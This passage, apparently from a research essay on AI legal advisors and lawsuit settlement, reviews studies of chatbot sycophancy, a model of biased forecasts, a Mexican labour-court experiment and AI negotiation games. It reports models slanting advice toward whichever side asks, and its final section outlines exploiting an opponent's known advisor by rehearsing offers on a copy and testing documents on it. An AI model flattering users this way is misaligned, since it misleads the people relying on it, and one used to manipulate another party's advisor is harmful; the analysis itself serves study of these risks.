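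Whether companies will keep doing this is less certain. Users liked the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini less, and most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred the agreeable chatbot. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it. If people disliked the wording, a developer could make an honest advisor more popular by making it more tactful. But if people dislike hearing that they may lose, each side has a reason to choose an advisor that flatters it.

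Some models have also sided against their users when siding with them would make someone else lose. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, told four models that the user and a friend had bet on a factual question, and asked who had won. They used 100 questions, with the user right on half of them, and ran each version of the prompt 50 times.

| Model | Backed the user when the user was right | Backed the user when the user was wrong |
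|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 85% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 18% |

An unbiased model's mistakes should favour the user and the friend equally often. GPT-4o and Gemini made more mistakes in the user's favour, while Claude and Mistral made more in the friend's. All four models were also more likely to choose whichever answer came last in the prompt, so the order in which someone describes a dispute could affect the answer.

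The reversal in Claude and Mistral disappeared when there was no bet and the user just asked "Am I right?" Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when helping the user would disadvantage another person. They did not test this explanation, and newer models may behave differently.

A lawsuit is like the bet because whatever the plaintiff gains, the defendant loses. But people don't usually describe it that way to a chatbot. "Do I have a case?" is closer to "Am I right?", so the reversal may not occur unless the user mentions what the other side stands to lose. A reversed bias wouldn't make the advice accurate either. Claude sided with the friend in 17 percent of the bets that the user had won, and a plaintiff given such advice might accept too little or drop a good claim.

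## How shared error and client-side bias combine

One small model can include all three views. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

Let q be the plaintiff's true chance of winning. Each side's forecast is q, plus a shift towards that side, plus a random error:

pP = q + bP + eP

pD = q − bD + eD

The terms bP and bD are the client-side biases of the plaintiff's and defendant's advisors. bD has a minus sign because a lower chance for the plaintiff favors the defendant. The errors eP and eD average zero and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of them fall within σ of zero. Their correlation is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

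The model adapts Priest and Klein's, in which neither side is biased and the two sides' errors are independent. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) sets out the original model formally.

### The gap and the price

Subtracting one forecast from the other gives the forecast gap:

pP − pD = B + (eP − eD), where B = bP + bD.

The true chance cancels out, so the gap doesn't depend on how strong the case is. On average the gap equals B, the combined bias. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

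σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

If the two sides have equal trial costs, they settle at J times the average of their forecasts. Equal biases cancel in that average, which leaves an error of (eP + eD)/2. The variance of this error is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

A higher correlation therefore keeps the gap closer to B but makes the price less accurate, because the two errors cancel less often. If ρ is 1, the gap is always B, and averaging the forecasts is no better than using one of them.

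In the $100,000 case, joint costs are $20,000, so the two sides reach an impasse when the gap exceeds 0.20. In the table, σ is 0.15 and the two advisors are equally biased. The typical pricing error is the standard deviation of the settlement around the payment that accurate forecasts would produce.

| | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Similar errors (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse if B = 0 | 17% | 2% |
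| Impasse if B = 0.10 | 32% | 15% |
| Impasse if B = 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| Impasse if B = 0.25 | 59% | 70% |
| Typical pricing error | $10,600 | $14,200 |

Making the two advisors' errors more alike halves the number of impasses when the combined bias is 0.10, but increases it when the combined bias is 0.25. At 0.25, the average gap between the forecasts is too wide for a deal, so the two sides settle only when random errors happen to bring the forecasts closer together, and this happens less often when the errors are similar.

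The more a trial costs, the larger the bias needed to reverse the effect. Lee and Klerman note that Priest and Klein's simulations set the savings from settling at a third of the judgment. In the $100,000 case, that would be about $33,300, and a combined bias of 0.25, or $25,000, would no longer exceed it. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 would then cut impasses from 35 to 19 percent.

In this model, the size of the gap between the two sides' forecasts is also unrelated to the error in their average. If the forecasts match, the sides learn that they can settle, but they still don't know whether the settlement price is right.

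### More accurate forecasts

Better models should reduce σ. The next table shows what happens if it falls by half.

| | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse, B = 0.10 and ρ = 0 | 32% | 17% |
| Impasse, B = 0.10 and ρ = 0.8 | 15% | 2% |
| Impasse, B = 0.25 and ρ = 0 | 59% | 68% |
| Impasse, B = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8 | 70% | 85% |
| Typical pricing error, ρ = 0 | $10,600 | $5,300 |
| Typical pricing error, ρ = 0.8 | $14,200 | $7,100 |

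Greater accuracy always improves the settlement price, but it increases settlements only if the combined bias is smaller than joint costs divided by J. In Priest and Klein's model, trials become rare as forecasts improve, but that result depends on neither side being biased. A company that improved its model's legal knowledge without making it less sycophantic could make impasses more common.

It is hard to say how small σ could become. Missing facts contribute to it and unsettled law does not, but Lera and colleagues cannot separate the two in their hardest cases. Accuracy probably also varies by type of dispute. Lera and colleagues found injury and other tort claims the easiest to predict, and business, intellectual property and property disputes among the hardest.

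### When only one advisor is biased

The two advisors' biases cancel in the settlement price only if they are equal. If the plaintiff's advisor adds 10 points and the defendant's advisor is neutral, the average settlement is $5,000 too high. A client who sincerely believes a flattering advisor can therefore profit from it.

Suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 0.5, σ is 0.15 and ρ is 0.8. A biased advisor shifts its forecast by 10 points. The table shows the plaintiff's average result after trial costs, counting both settlements and trials.

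| | Defendant's advisor neutral | Defendant's advisor biased |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's advisor neutral | $49,800 | $44,300 |
| Plaintiff's advisor biased | $52,800 | $45,000 |

Each side does better with a biased advisor, whichever kind the other side has, because the more favorable settlements outweigh the cost of extra trials. But if both have biased advisors, half of their disputes end in impasse, and each side is about $4,800 worse off on average than if both advisors had been neutral.

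This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by doing something that leaves both worse off when both do it. People therefore have a reason to prefer flattery even if they don't enjoy it. The advantage disappears if the bias is large enough, because too few disputes then settle.

### What the model leaves out

Normally distributed errors make little sense when a case's outcome is nearly certain. If the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 90 percent and their advisor adds 5 percentage points, the plaintiff's forecast in the model exceeds 100 percent more than a third of the time. This almost never happens when the true chance is 50 percent, so the percentages above apply best to close cases.

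Priest and Klein avoided the problem by applying the errors to the facts instead, so the two sides rarely disagree much about a clear case. The small model has the same average gap in clear and close cases, so it probably predicts too many impasses in clear ones.

This analysis also leaves out private information. In *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, Waldfogel (1998) found that the pattern of plaintiff wins at trial fitted differing expectations better than private information. However, one-sided win rates in cases that courts decided before trial suggested that private information matters early on. The omission is serious because many people consult a chatbot at that stage, before the two sides have exchanged documents.

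The model's two sides do not bargain strategically either, so they never lose a possible deal by asking for too much. Gelbach (2016) proves that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the beliefs, win rates and trial rates of any other litigation model, including models with a different rule for going to trial. The simple rule is therefore less restrictive than it looks, but realistic bargaining could still change the percentages considerably.

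The model also leaves out what each side could learn from the other's forecast. Lee and Klerman discuss Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate and knows that the other knows theirs. If that applied to lawsuits, the two sides could close the gap between their forecasts just by showing them to each other. But people may start from different beliefs, and Lee and Klerman doubt that bargainers will always reveal their estimates truthfully.

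Finally, the model assumes that each side replaces its own estimate with the advisor's. Whether the sides do this is one of the main questions dividing the three views.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ on how large B is, how large ρ is, whether people act on the forecast, and who bears the pricing error. The hope that a common forecast brings settlement depends on a small B and a large ρ. The worry about shared mistakes is compatible with both conditions because it concerns the settlement price. The claim that advisors harden their own clients' positions requires a large B.

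**How large is B?** The relevant figure is the bias that remains after clients have allowed for it. A plaintiff who knows that a chatbot usually adds 10 points can subtract them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, model this with two users who start from different beliefs and consult an AI that slants the same information towards each of them. Each user subtracts the slant they expect and averages the result with their own belief. The gap after advice is

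(1 − w) × the original gap + w × the slant they failed to subtract,

where w is the weight they give the AI and the slant is the total for both users.

Suppose the plaintiff starts with an estimate of 0.7 and the defendant with 0.4. Each gives the AI's answer the same weight as its own estimate, and the AI slants its answer by 0.10 in favor of whichever side is asking. If both sides subtract the slant, the gap between them falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and they can settle. If neither does, the gap still narrows, to 0.25, but not enough for them to settle. Slanted advice widens the gap only if the slant they fail to subtract, added across both sides, is larger than the original gap of 0.30.

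Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, who made decisions such as how much to invest or give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed (82 percent) had expected the opposite. When the experimenters made the chatbot about twice as slanted, it no longer brought people significantly closer, but it did not push them apart either.

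This is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme, but weaker evidence about disputes. The participants were not negotiating with each other, and they all worked from the same task description, so nobody could leave out a damaging email. The effect was also only about a fifth of the original difference between the two groups. A reduction of that size would narrow a forecast gap of 0.30 to about 0.24, which is still too wide for the $100,000 case to settle.

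People who used AI less than weekly moved less towards each other than more frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to infrequent users underestimating AI's sycophancy, though the comparison was not randomised. If this explanation is right, the most vulnerable litigants are those who turn to a chatbot for the first time because they have a dispute.

**How large is ρ?** The relevant baseline is the advice people would get without AI, and the two sides' errors are not independent in that case either. Klerman and colleagues point out that the two sides usually know many of the same things. For example, a dismissed worker knows something about their own performance, and the employer can ask the supervisor how the worker was treated.

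Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlations measured for AI models are much higher, though they may overstate how similar the models' mistakes are. When B is 0.10, raising the error correlation ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 through AI use reduces impasses from 30 to 15 percent. If the two sides' lawyers work in the same field and already have a correlation of 0.5, impasses fall only from 25 to 15 percent. The correlation might not reach 0.8 if the two clients give the same model different accounts.

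If people ignore the forecast, neither ρ nor B matters, and they negotiate with whatever biases they already had. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice and the AI as more trustworthy. But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without any advice.

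Those averages could hide some convergence, because generous people might have given less and others more. But people's planned donations before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. People might defer to AI more in a lawsuit, because a forecast concerns what a court will do, while a donation depends on what the donor wants. That is less certain because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depended on personal preferences. Partial trust is the most reasonable assumption, and it reduces both the benefit of a common forecast and the harm of a biased one.

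With a combined bias of 0.10, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 saves the two sides an average of about $3,500 in trial costs per dispute but makes the typical pricing error about $3,600 larger. These amounts are not equivalent, because the error only moves money from one side to the other. Two insurance companies that met in hundreds of disputes would accept the trade-off if the errors were random.

An individual with one lawsuit cannot average out the errors, but a trial is a much bigger gamble than a settlement. When the plaintiff's chance of winning is 0.5, the standard deviation is $50,000 for the verdict and $14,200 for the settlement. Random pricing errors therefore give even a cautious person little reason to prefer a trial.

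Errors that repeatedly favour the same kind of party are a stronger objection. ρ does not measure them, because it describes how alike the two forecasts are within one dispute, not whether the same mistake recurs in others. Lera and colleagues note that in routine state court cases, a company that files many lawsuits often faces an individual without a lawyer. Such a company can compare many forecasts with their outcomes and learn which way the model errs, while the individual sees only one forecast.

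## What happened when both sides had the same forecast or the same AI

The small model assumes that people act on the forecasts they receive. Joyce Sadka, Enrique Seira and Christopher Woodruff tested that assumption between 2016 and 2018 by giving forecasts to people with real disputes at the Mexico City Labour Court. More recent experiments have given AI models to everyone in a negotiation, but the participants were making business deals or playing games, not settling lawsuits.

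### Forecasts at the Mexico City Labour Court

More than 95 percent of the court's cases come from dismissed workers who say their employer did not pay severance. The law entitles them to at least 90 days' wages, but Sadka and colleagues found that workers received only about half of that minimum on average. About 55 percent of cases settled, compared with 80 percent of similar disputes in the United States and 90 percent in Sweden. Cases that did not settle often took years, and more than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing.

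The researchers trained statistical models on concluded cases, at first about 2,000 from one section of the court and later 5,005 from five sections. The models used details such as the worker's wage, industry and years in the job to predict how a case would end, how long it would take and how much the worker would collect. An assistant spent about five minutes explaining the predictions, which fitted on one sheet of paper. On one example sheet, the worker's legal entitlement was about 44,000 pesos and the expected payment was about 19,000.

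The experiment had three phases, and in each the researchers chose at random who would receive a forecast.

| | Ongoing cases | First hearings | Before suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to May 2016 | October 2016 to February 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
| Cases or workers | 636 | 1,096 | 1,929 |
| Number assigned a forecast | 315 | 768 | 925 |
| Who received it | Both sides, same sheet | Both sides, different sheets | Worker only |
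| Settled without a forecast | 6.2% the same day | 16.5% the same day | 38.7% within two months |
| Increase with a forecast | 5.2 points | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |

The increase at first hearings just missed even a lenient test of statistical significance, but it is close to the other two.

Before they saw a forecast, both sides expected to win. In the ongoing cases, workers put their own chance of winning at 79 percent on average, and the firms' lawyers put the firms' chance at 68 percent. Those add up to 147 percent, a forecast gap of 47 percentage points, compared with 20 points at first hearings. Sadka and colleagues compared the two sides of the same case in the 2018 version of their paper and found a gap of about 25 points. The models gave workers a 41 percent chance in the ongoing cases and 33 percent at first hearings.

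Workers who had not yet sued put their chance of winning at 89 percent, and seeing the forecast lowered this by only 6 points on average. If their real chances were like those in the earlier phases, their estimates moved roughly an eighth of the way towards the forecast. Only 30 percent of workers lowered their estimate, so those who did must have lowered it by at least 20 points on average. A minority who took the forecast seriously could account for the extra settlements.

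These results support the idea that excessive optimism prevents settlement, but they don't show that both sides need to see the same forecast, because settlements rose by a similar amount when only the worker saw one. Correcting the more optimistic side may be enough, although the phases involved different kinds of cases and the researchers did not compare them in a single randomised test.

At first hearings, both sides' sheets showed the predicted settlement. The worker's sheet added how often workers collected nothing after a court ruling, while the firm's added how much workers collected when they won. Each side therefore saw the figure most likely to make it cautious, so these sheets also differed from what a flattering advisor would provide.

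Sharing a forecast seems to have moved settlements only slightly toward the predicted amount, so an error in the forecast would have had only a small effect on the price. Among the cases that settled, 29 percent of those with a forecast settled within 25 percent of the predicted amount, compared with 24 percent of those without one. The two sides apparently used the forecast more as a reason to negotiate than as a price.

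Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate forecast can perpetuate an old injustice. Many employers pay wages partly in cash, which makes it hard for workers to prove what they earned, and some firms avoid paying what the court orders. Forecasts based on past cases build in these problems as if they were permanent. The worker in the example would learn that 19,000 pesos is a realistic sum, despite being legally entitled to 44,000. That is useful to someone deciding whether to settle, but if every worker lowers their demands, firms have less reason to start paying the full amount.

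### The forecast worked only when the worker was there

In the first two phases, the worker attended only 18 percent of hearings. At the other hearings, the worker's lawyer received the sheet instead. The firm nearly always sent a lawyer. The table combines the two phases and shows the effect on the day of the hearing and about three and a half years later.

| | Worker absent | Worker present |
|---|---|---|
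| Settled the same day without a forecast | 11% | 23% |
| Effect of the forecast the same day | +1.6 points | +15.0 points |
| Settled within 42 months without a forecast | 44% | 50% |
| Effect of the forecast after 42 months | −2.2 points | +8.7 points |

When the worker was absent, lawyers for both sides had a forecast, and it had no detectable effect on settlement. This counts against the view that a common forecast brings settlement. The workers' lawyers had something to learn from the forecast, since they were about as overconfident as their clients when the researchers surveyed them. In Gans's model, whoever buys a forecast also decides whether to settle, but here the client could learn of the forecast only through a lawyer.

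Sadka and colleagues conclude that the lawyers probably did not pass the forecast on to their clients. A private lawyer in this court typically charges 2,000 pesos (about $100) to file a case and then takes 30 percent of what the worker recovers. The median lawyer in their survey had more than 30 cases open, so losing one matters little if another pays well. A dismissed worker has only one case and needs the money soon, so the worker may want to accept an offer that the lawyer would rather refuse. This gives the lawyer a reason to withhold a discouraging forecast.

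The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, as this explanation predicts. But only 132 cases involved public lawyers, who earn a fixed salary, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect among their clients. Nobody recorded what the lawyers told their clients, and some may have passed on the figures without convincing them.

Workers who attend a hearing may also be more willing to settle than those who stay away. The researchers checked for this using the time of the hearing, which the court assigned at random and which affected whether workers came. The result barely changed. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research centre CSAE, Seira says the team had not expected the worker's presence to matter.

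A chatbot gives its forecast directly to the client, so a lawyer cannot withhold it. This is an advantage if the forecast is sound, but the lawyer might have been the only person to correct one that was too optimistic.

Seira also says on the podcast that the effect stayed constant for four years, which would mean that the forecasts led to additional settlements rather than just earlier ones. The evidence for this is weaker than Seira's claim suggests. The effect was 13 points larger with the worker present than without on the day, and the gap was still 11 points later. But the effect on cases where the worker was present fell from 15 points to about 9. If forecasts made no lasting difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 16 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for workers with private lawyers, for whom the effect after 42 months was about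 15 points.

The raw settlement rates also make the lasting effect look larger than it probably was. By 2020, 48 percent of cases assigned a forecast had settled, compared with 41 percent of the others. However, 71 percent of the cases assigned a forecast came from first hearings, compared with 51 percent of the others, and new cases settle more readily than old ones. The estimates in the table, which adjust for the section of the court, imply almost no lasting change across all cases, because a small decrease when the worker was absent offsets the larger increase when the worker was present. The estimates with and without the worker present are both imprecise, but they suggest that a forecast should go to the person whose dispute it is.

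### Was it the forecast or the conciliator?

After explaining the sheet, the assistants asked the two sides whether they wanted to negotiate with a conciliator, a court employee who helps people settle. The forecast might have worked only because it led people to negotiate with a conciliator. In *Overconfidence and Settlement in a Mexican Labor Court*, Seira, Sadka and Woodruff (2017) describe another group in the first phase who had to speak to a conciliator before their hearing but received no forecast. This group helps to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of seeing a conciliator.

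According to the 2018 version by Sadka and colleagues, 351 cases were in the forecast group, 360 in the conciliator group and 365 in a group with neither. About 6 percent of cases in the last group settled the same day. The forecast raised that rate by 5.1 percentage points and the conciliator by 5.4, but both had an effect only when the worker was present. Five to seven months later, the effect in cases where the worker had been present was about 15 points for the forecast and 25 for the conciliator, although the samples were too small to show that conciliators did better.

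So experienced conciliators with no statistical model achieved at least as much as the forecast. They explained each side's rights and helped the two sides talk. This may have lowered their expectations as well, and may have helped with disagreements about fairness, which a forecast does not address.

The researchers later tested a leaflet that told people they could resolve the conflict that day and that conciliators were available. It had no effect on settlement. The forecast therefore did more than remind people that conciliation existed, though a leaflet is easier to ignore than a five-minute explanation of their own case.

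Everyone who received a forecast also had a conciliator nearby, but no one was required to meet the conciliator after seeing the forecast. So the experiment can't show whether the two work better together or whether a forecast works alone. The second question matters for someone who gets a forecast from a chatbot at home and then has to approach the other side without help.

The results influenced a national labour law that Mexico passed in 2019. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, workers and employers must now attend conciliation before a lawsuit, and the worker must attend in person.

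### What the workers received

More settlements could be bad for workers if they accept too little. To check, Sadka and colleagues compared what workers had received by 2020, when almost 90 percent of the cases from the first two phases had ended. They subtracted legal fees and discounted later payments by 50 percent a year. That rate is high, but it was the median workers gave when asked how they valued money now against money later. Using 30 percent gave similar results.

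The average payout in pesos did not change significantly, but a measure that gives more weight to small payments rose when the worker was present to see the forecast. Fewer workers seem to have ended up with nothing, and fewer won very large awards. Most of the additional settlements were for modest amounts. In the raw count, court rulings that left the worker with nothing fell from 27 to 20 percent of cases, although part of the drop may again come from the different mix of cases.

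The comparison may understate the benefit of settling, because it counts court awards even when the firm never paid them. In the 17 cases where workers won and collected something, they collected only 52 percent of the award.

For a typical worker, the forecast probably led to a better result, since a small payment now is worth more than a poor chance of a large one in several years. But a worker with an unusually strong case could have done worse by settling. The models could not identify such a case if its strength depended on something missing from the court file, such as a witness.

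Among the workers who had not yet sued, those who had received a forecast were 7 percentage points less likely two months later to have stopped paying for a basic service such as water or electricity, and 7 points less likely to have lacked money for food. They did not report being significantly happier.

It is less clear whether firms benefited overall, and the researchers did not measure this. If some of the new settlements replaced cases that the firm would have won, the firm paid money it would otherwise have kept, though it saved legal costs and avoided the risk of a larger award.

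### Why business deals are different

The newer experiments gave every side AI help, but they tested negotiations over deals rather than lawsuits. In the $100,000 lawsuit, settling saves the two sides a combined $20,000, whatever price they agree on. AI can make a settlement more likely, but it cannot increase that saving. In a business deal, the two sides can increase their combined gain by trading things they value differently, such as when a buyer pays more for faster delivery.

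People negotiating a deal usually have a fairly good idea of what will happen if the talks fail, whereas litigants have to predict a verdict. Experiments with deals therefore test AI as a source of proposals and tactics, and we can learn little from them about disagreements over who would win in court. They are more relevant to disputes over several issues, which the two sides may value differently. For example, a dismissed worker may care more about getting a good reference than the employer minds writing one, and separating parents may have different preferences about holidays and weekdays.

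*When AI Joins the Table*, by Rana and co-authors, compared AI help for one side with AI help for both in an experiment where 120 executives negotiated simulated business deals. According to *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of Rana's podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, when only one side had a language model, buyers with AI gained 48.2 percent more than their counterparts and sellers with AI gained 40.6 percent more. When both sides had one, their joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than in negotiations without AI.

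If the same pattern held in a dispute over several issues, giving both sides AI would be much better than giving it to one. But 120 people make only 60 pairs, or about 15 for each condition (AI for neither side, the buyer only, the seller only or both) if the researchers divided them evenly. An 84 percent effect from so few pairs will probably shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The executives also had training in how to use AI for negotiation and an hour to prepare with it, which few people in a family quarrel would have. Rana also has a commercial interest in the result, since AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)* promotes a website and workflows for sales and procurement teams.

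### Advice that people can ignore

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how much control people give the AI. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and knew only their own value for each colour. Players took turns proposing a swap, and the other two each decided in private whether to accept. Over nine turns, a group could make everyone better off by moving chips to the players who valued them most.

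Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the move the player had planned, and a delegate moved for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others had used it. The table compares each group's total gain with that of groups without AI, which achieved 53.7 percent of the maximum.

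| Form of help | Change in group gains | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining players preferred no AI. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three forms of help. The groups without AI came from an earlier study that recruited and paid people in the same way. Because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to play without AI, comparisons with them are weaker than those between the three forms of help.

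Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to players filtering the advice. In games with the advisor, accepted offers that used its help created about 20 percent more joint value than offers that players made alone. But players often ignored or changed its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as swapping one chip for one. Time pressure probably contributed, since the model took about ten seconds to respond and players had only a minute for each proposal.

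Most people who ask a chatbot about a dispute are using it as an advisor, the role in which AI helped least in this game. Players didn't act on good suggestions, and in Mexico City, lawyers seem not to have passed the forecast on to their clients. In both cases, the quality of the advice mattered less than whether someone acted on it. Being able to reject advice also lets people reject bad advice, but this game is little evidence of how well they do that, because the researchers had designed the AI to play better than people.

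The game also leaves out the main difficulty in a lawsuit, which is that neither side knows what it will get if they don't settle. Players who didn't trade kept their chips and knew what those were worth to them, so neither optimism about a verdict nor an overly favorable forecast could prevent a trade.

### Copies of one model that fail to agree

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that copies of the same model did not agree easily when negotiating for different groups, even though they might be expected to understand each other. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, each represented one group and were instructed to get the most for it. They chose between four plans, and everyone knew what each plan would pay each group. If any representative voted no, all three groups received a fallback payment.

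Two of the plans were better than the fallback for everyone. A third gave the proposer's group the most but left another group worse off than the fallback. In all 60 games, that group's representative began by asking for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer then made a single final offer.

In one game, the fallback gave the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The proposer could have offered 57, 47 and 50, but offered 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone received the fallback.

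Only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. In both versions, the proposer had a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. The counts added no new information, since anyone could work them out from the payments. Even with the counts, the model offered a plan that helped everyone about as often as it would have by choosing at random.

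The games involved no private information or conflicting forecasts, so these cannot explain the failures. Every game had deals that all three groups would prefer to the fallback, and the voters approved such a deal whenever one was proposed. They also rejected all 83 offers that would have reduced their group's points. The proposer failed to anticipate how another copy of the same model would vote. Two negotiators who use the same model and have the same facts may therefore still fail to find a deal that benefits both.

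Results from GPT-4.1 were similar. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played in two versions. Only two of the 24 final offers passed when all three representatives had to agree. Under majority rule, 15 passed, all at one group's expense. A lawsuit between two parties resembles requiring everyone to agree, because neither party can impose a settlement on the other.

Ali let the proposer make only one final offer, which makes impasse more likely than in most disputes. A defendant who turns down $70,000 can usually make a counteroffer. A neutral system could also have proposed one of the plans that helped everyone, without having to favour a group of its own.

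Another experiment had almost the opposite result. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts 9,840 times. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller, which should have made agreement harder, but the models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time. The experiments used different models, rules and payoffs, so neither gives a general rate at which AI negotiators agree. The experiment with the lower rate does show that an impasse can come from how a model chooses its demands, even when it knows the value of every outcome.

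### An experiment that would separate the three views

None of these studies gave the two sides of a dispute private AI advisors whose forecasts might conflict. The Mexican researchers wrote the forecasts themselves, without flattery. Participants in the AI experiments had no verdict to predict.

The motorcycle case would suit such a test. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to negotiate without AI, with an advisor for one side, with a private advisor for each side, or with one forecast that both see. If private advisors make their clients less willing to compromise, pairs with two of them should fail to settle more often than pairs without AI. If the main benefit is correcting the more optimistic side, as the Mexican results suggest, an advisor for that side alone should help nearly as much as the shared forecast. Comparing the settlements with the judge's award would also show whether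 shared errors changed the settlement price.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If AI cut impasses from 30 to 15 percent, as in one of the small model's examples, an 80 percent chance of detecting the change would require about 120 pairs in each group, or 480 in total, almost ten times as many as in Babcock and colleagues' 1997 experiment.

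## How a known advisor can be exploited

A party that knows which AI model the other side consults can use the same model to find out roughly what advice the other side is getting and test what would change that advice. This is a deliberate search for weaknesses in the other side's advisor, unlike shared errors, which nobody intends.

Learning which model the other side uses can be easy. Alan Tillman, the defendant in the Kansas trademark lawsuit Airbnb v. Tillman, had no lawyer. When Airbnb's lawyers questioned him, he said that ChatGPT had helped draft nearly every document in the case. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that he later told them which program and type of account were involved.

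### Rehearsing offers on a copy

Suppose both sides of the $100,000 case put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5, so the settlement range runs from $40,000 to $60,000 and they would normally settle at $50,000. But the defendant opens the same chatbot the plaintiff uses, describes the case as the plaintiff would, and asks whether to accept $41,000, then $42,000, and so on. The chatbot recommends rejecting $41,000 and accepting $42,000. If the plaintiff follows the same advice, the defendant can offer $42,000 instead of $50,000 and save $8,000.

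The advice is right that $42,000 is better for the plaintiff than a trial. But the plaintiff asked only whether the offer beat a trial, not whether the defendant would pay more. Avoiding a trial saves the two sides $20,000 in total, and the plaintiff gets $2,000 of that.

Rehearsal can also prevent an impasse, because a party can use it to learn the least the other side will accept. In Shavell's example of private information, some cases went to trial because the plaintiff could not tell how much each defendant would pay.

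The defendant can gain even if the prediction is sometimes wrong. Suppose the defendant makes one final offer and a refusal leads to trial. Offering $42,000 then costs the defendant less on average than a certain settlement at $50,000 if the plaintiff accepts more than 56 percent of the time.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give a rough idea of how well a copy might predict the original advisor's answer. They asked 20 AI set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, to decide hard appeal cases. When the models saw only the facts and the legal question, they gave their most common answer to a case between 71 and 97 percent of the time. If a plaintiff's advisor endorsed $42,000 71 percent of the time, the offer would cost the defendant $47,200 on average. At 97 percent, it would cost $42,500. But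 Suttle and Lillis repeated the same prompt, while a defendant has to guess what the plaintiff typed.

The defendant also has to run the copy in the plaintiff's position rather than just ask a model what the plaintiff would accept. In Ali's bargaining games, a model often proposed deals that another copy of the same model then rejected. No known experiment has tested this kind of rehearsal in a dispute between people.

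### Shaping what the advisor reads

A party can also influence the other side's advisor through the documents it sends, since the other side will probably upload them. Lawyers have always written letters to persuade, but a party that knows which advisor the other side uses can now test each draft on the same advisor before sending it.

Older models gave different forecasts when the same evidence came in a different order. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, collected 657 Chinese civil cases and asked six models to predict the judgments. When both sides had submitted evidence, they tried putting each side's evidence last. Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 1.8 percent of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4 percent when the defendant's did. The courts had rejected every claim in 17.2 percent of cases. GPT-4o's corresponding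 figures were 29.8 and 28.8 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

The more documents the plaintiff had compared with the defendant, the more the models tended to overpredict complete wins for the plaintiff. This evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues compared different cases instead of adding documents to the same one. If the effect is real, someone could exploit it by splitting one long record into several exhibits.

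Suttle and Lillis tested whether the quality of the arguments affected newer models' decisions. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Each of the 20 set-ups then acted as the judge, reading the facts and one argument for each side before choosing a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates, and the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If argument quality made no difference, each advocate would have won about half the time.

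Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
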